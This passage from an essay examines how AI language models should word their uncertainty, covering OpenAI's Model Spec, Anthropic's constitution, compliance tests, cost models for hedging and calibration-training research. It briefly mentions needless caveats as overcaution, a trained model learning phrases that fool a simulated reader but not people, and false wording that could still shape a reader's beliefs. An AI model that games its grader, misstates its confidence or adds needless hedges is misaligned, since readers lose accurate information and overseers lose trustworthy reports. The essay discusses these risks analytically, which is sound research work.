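OpenAI added that this was no reason to avoid expressing uncertainty. The model should first try to become more certain by reasoning or using tools, then express any doubt that remains. For example, if a user asks for the population of Paraguay, the model should search for a current estimate instead of reciting an old census figure.

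As a rule of thumb, the model should mention uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, change what the user does. The warning should be more explicit when the doubt or the potential harm is greater. OpenAI suggested "I don't know" when the model has no leading guess, "I think" or "it might be" when its guess has a decent chance of being wrong, and "if my sources are correct" when the reason for the doubt matters. It didn't define a decent chance. It also preferred everyday language to percentages unless the user or developer asks for them, although in Tao and colleagues' test GPT-5's percentages separated right answers from wrong ones much better than its hedges did.

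In some of the Spec's examples, the verdict on a hedge depends on whether the answer is right. In one, a user asks for the MD5 hash of "hello", a string of 32 characters that a computer calculates from the word. The model can recall this hash because it appears widely on the web. Stating it flatly is fine, but adding "If I remember correctly" is a minor fault. For the rarer word "gremlin", a wrong hash is a violation even when prefaced with "I believe". A grader who has the correct hash can easily apply this standard, but the model has to word its answer without a correct hash to check against.

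To make that choice, the model needs to know how much better each outcome is than the next, and the ranking gives only their order. Both sets of made-up scores below fit the ranking:

| Outcome | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Confident right answer | 10 | 10 |
| Hedged right answer | 8 | 5 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged wrong answer | −10 | −5 |
| Confident wrong answer | −30 | −6 |

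With the first set, a model gets the best average score by withholding answers that are less than about 56% likely to be right, hedging those between 56% and 91%, and stating the rest flatly. With the second set, it should withhold answers below 37.5% and state the rest flatly, so its behaviour would be consistent with OpenAI's ranking even though it never hedged.

The advice on uncertainty was also a "guideline", the lowest of the Spec's five levels of authority, so developers and users could easily override it. A company could ask its chatbot to sound decisive. The rule against lying had more authority and also prohibited withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding, but the Spec didn't specify when leaving out a hedge counts as withholding such information.

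OpenAI changed its Model Spec twice in the second half of 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August edition added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", clarified how to handle false premises in a question, and removed guidance for models that don't reason before answering. The October edition reorganised the rules around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of the values is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of.

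In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October edition with its predecessor and found them similar overall in philosophy and practice. Individual rules may still have changed. OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style advice, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that style should now depend more on users' preferences. It therefore matters whether a hedge counts as style or as honesty. A user who dislikes "probably" may reasonably ask for shorter sentences, but a model that drops the word and keeps the claim changes what it tells the user.

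Anthropic gives Claude less detailed instructions. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about how confident it is, and generally to avoid being deliberately vague. It also lists needless caveats among the signs of too much caution. These instructions rule out false confidence and defensive hedging, but they don't specify any phrases or how much doubt calls for a caveat. They also rely on Claude having a single level of confidence to report, which Gani and colleagues' results put in doubt.

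Under Google's policy guidelines for its Gemini app, the model should avoid factual errors that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances. This helps identify which mistakes matter most, but it doesn't help a model choose between "is" and "may be".

### Testing whether models comply

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's test of how well its models follow the Spec. The test uses 596 short conversations that cover 225 of the Spec's clauses, each with a note on what counts as compliance. GPT-5 Thinking graded every response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a response passed if its median grade was 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

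These figures cover the whole Spec, so they don't show how well the models hedge. With fewer than three conversations per clause on average, the test could detect only a gross failure to follow any one rule. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the test doesn't weight its conversations by importance or by how often such questions arise. The test also came out in March, before both later revisions.

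Adding more conversations wouldn't solve the main difficulty, which is that a grader can see whether one answer contains a hedge, but not whether the model hedges more often when it is wrong. A model that put "I think" before every uncertain-looking claim could pass each conversation even if its hedges didn't help readers judge which claims were likely to be wrong. A test of the hedging rules would have to compare wording with accuracy or internal confidence over hundreds of answers, as the tests of faithful hedging do.

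OpenAI's March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing". OpenAI says the change reflects user feedback and presents it as an improvement in conversational flow. Such feedback probably favours removing hedges, because users easily notice a tiresome caveat but seldom find out that a flat statement needed one.

### When a hedge is worth adding

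The sizes missing from OpenAI's ranking depend on how much a mistake harms the reader and how much effort it takes to check an answer. In the earlier example, the speaker gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and hedges 30 of the 100, including 15 of the wrong ones. We can assume that accepting a wrong answer does the reader 10 units of harm, and that a check takes effort equivalent to 3 units and always reveals the right answer.

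| What the reader checks | Cost of checking | Cost of accepted errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Everything | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| 30 answers picked at random | 90 | 140 | 230 |
| The 30 hedged answers | 90 | 50 | 140 |

Checking random answers is worse than checking none, so the hedges help by showing the reader where to look. If q is the chance that an answer is wrong, checking it is worthwhile when

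10 × q > 3, or q > 30%

Half of the hedged answers are wrong, so they are worth checking. About 7% of the unhedged ones are wrong, and checking all 70 would cost 210 and prevent losses of only 50.

If the speaker becomes more cautious and hedges 20 more answers, 2 of which are wrong, a reader who checks every hedged answer ends up 40 worse off. The reader's total rises to 180, with 150 from checking and 30 from the 3 errors still accepted. If the speaker hedges all 100 answers, each has a 20% chance of being wrong. That is below the threshold for checking, so a sensible reader ignores the hedges and the total is 200, the same as with no hedges.

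The threshold for checking falls as the stakes rise. If a wrong answer means a loss of 100, as it might for a drug dose, checking is worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds 3%. Checking only the hedged answers then leads to a total loss of 590, compared with 300 for checking everything. The reader should check every dose, and one clear instruction to do so works better than hedging each answer. If a wrong answer means a loss of only 2, checking is never worthwhile, because each check is itself a loss of 3. A hedge on such a trivial question may still be honest, but it won't reduce the reader's losses.

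These sums assume that the reader acts on the hedges. In Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, participants who saw first-person hedges reported searching the web for only about a third of the hedged answers. If the reader checks 10 of the 30 and catches 5 errors, the total is 180, so the hedges save 20 instead of 60. Much of their value depends on how easy it is to check an answer, so there is good reason to put a link or the name of a source beside the hedge.

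The example also explains the middle of OpenAI's ranking. A reader who checks everything doubtful loses 3 whether the model gives a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer or no answer, because each leads to one check. The three differ only for readers who sometimes accept a hedged answer without checking it, and who then lose nothing if it is right and 10 if it is wrong. OpenAI was therefore right to rank a hedged wrong answer below no answer, but only because people don't always heed the hedge.

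### What a speaker must know to say "probably"

A hedge can save the reader money and still misstate how sure the speaker is. In the example, the reader would check the same 30 answers whether the model wrote "Probably 1869" or "I'm not sure, but it may be 1869." Only the second phrase would be accurate, because half of the hedged answers are wrong and "probably" normally means more likely than not.

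*Hedged Assertion* (Benton and van Elswyk, 2020) points out that philosophers have written a great deal about what a speaker must know before she may assert something, but have mostly studied plain statements and neglected hedged ones. A popular view, defended by Timothy Williamson, is that one should assert only what one knows. This would explain why "It's raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds odd, while "It's probably raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds fine. The hedge lets a speaker put the claim forward without presenting herself as knowing it.

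She must still meet some standard, because "It's probably raining, but I have no idea how likely that is" sounds odd too. The standard might be belief, which would require her only to be more confident of rain than not. A stricter standard would require her to know that rain is likely given her evidence. An optimistic gambler who sincerely believes that his horse will probably win, but has no grounds for it, meets the first standard and fails the second.

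The same choice arises for models. Faithful hedging resembles the belief standard, so a model that is faithful but overconfident is in the gambler's position. The stricter standard also requires calibration, or at least some good reason to think the confidence is accurate. It is clearly better for a reader who has to decide whether to check, because errors can harm the reader even when the hedging is faithful. But a model can't meet this standard by examining its own confidence, so its developer has to compare that confidence with the facts.

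Lotteries suggest another problem with rules that drop the hedge above a set probability. Suppose you hold one of a million tickets and the winner has been drawn, but neither of us has heard the result. I can say that your ticket has almost certainly lost. If I say simply that it has lost, you may fairly ask how I know, and a probability of 99.9999% doesn't seem to be a good enough answer. If that reaction is right, no probability is high enough by itself to justify a plain statement. A rule such as "drop the hedge above 95%" would let a model present a likely outcome as something it had found out. The model could avoid this by giving its grounds, as in "I haven't seen the result, but the odds were a million to one".

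### Four proposals

Researchers disagree about how a model should choose its words. One option is to give a number from a fixed scale, as the IPCC's guidance and the forensic scales would allow. Developers can check numbers against outcomes, and readers don't have to guess what a word means. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* surveyed 53 papers and found that 61% of the methods expressed uncertainty in numbers, while 19% worked hedges naturally into the text.

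But people tend to read 50% as approximate and 52% as exact, so a model that writes "52%" implies precision it may not have. Its choice of number may also partly reflect how often people write that number. The same paper counted percentages in several collections of text and found that 100 was especially common in newspapers, where people often say they are completely certain, and that 50 was more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. A developer can address much of this problem by correcting the model's numbers against answers marked right or wrong and rounding them, or by giving a range. On subjects where too few answers have been marked, a number still has little to support it.

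Models can also use natural wording that matches their internal confidence. This suits conversation and follows the ordinary expectation that speakers say what they think. A model that is confident but wrong still sounds confident, though a correction like Yeh and colleagues' can reduce this problem. Differences between readers are harder to deal with, because words matched to a typical reader's interpretation still mislead readers who interpret them differently.

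In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) instead judge the wording by its effect on the reader. They call a model linguistically calibrated if its answers let readers make well-calibrated forecasts about related questions. They first trained a version of Llama 2 to include statements such as "I estimate a 30% chance" in its paragraphs, then rewarded it based on how accurate a reader's forecasts were. This produced better-calibrated forecasts than training the model for factual accuracy alone, with similar accuracy.

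Such rewards need a scoring rule that favours honest probabilities. One is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to whatever turned out to be true. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Readers who come away 70% sure will score −0.61 on average, those left at 50% will score −0.69, and those who are 95% sure because of a confident tone will score −0.93. In this case, overconfident wording does more damage than leaving the reader undecided. The score also reflects length, tone and anything else that affects belief, which a method based only on hedge words would miss.

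Real readers are too slow for this kind of training, so Band and colleagues used a language model to simulate them. A model could learn phrases that work on the simulated reader but fail on people. Tests with people can catch this, and a related method did well in one. In *LACIE* (2024), Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal trained a speaker model on the reactions of a listener model. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* explains that the training compared answers by how uncertain the speaker was, whether the listener accepted them and whether they were correct. When people judged the trained model's answers, they accepted 47% fewer wrong ones and about as many right ones as before.

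A deeper worry is that a false sentence can give a reader an accurate belief. In Budescu and colleagues' experiment, the typical reader took "very unlikely" to mean a one-in-three chance. A model might best convey a 5% risk to such a reader by writing "there is no chance of this", which is false. That would improve the reader's forecast, but it would mislead anyone who took the sentence literally and break the developer's rules on honesty. Developers could avoid this by rewarding the model only for choosing among phrases that are true on a published scale. The model could still write "very unlikely (about 5%)", which would probably inform the reader better too.

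The fourth proposal is to imitate how people convey doubt. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* argues that a model should use its phrases consistently, explain why it is unsure, and adapt to the user's knowledge and tolerance for risk. Current models fall well short of this. The researchers put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models while giving them different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. In a neutral setting, most models expressed uncertainty in words or numbers but not both, or didn't express it at all. When a model played a citizen addressing a monarch, it almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both ways. How well the wording matched the model's accuracy also varied greatly between roles.

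People hedge more when they speak to a superior, and they soften bad news. This softening may be why listeners in one experiment took "possible" to mean a higher chance for deafness than for insomnia, even though the two were equally common. A model that copied these habits would make its hedges less informative. Copying them could also make the model seem more like a person with something to lose, and so encourage the misplaced trust that Maynard describes.

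The paper replies that its goal is not to make models seem more human. It argues that people will treat a conversational system somewhat like a person whatever its makers do, so the system should at least meet the expectations this creates. This argument is convincing for consistency and for giving reasons, which help readers whether or not they think of the model as a person. It is much weaker for politeness and deference, which models don't need to copy.

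Adapting to the user can also conflict with consistency. If a model describes the same 70% chance as "probably" to a bold user and "possibly" to a nervous one, they can't compare its answers or learn what its words mean. The model can instead keep the word the same and vary the advice. For example, it could tell both users that the mushroom in their photograph is probably edible, and tell anyone who plans to eat it to have an expert check it first.
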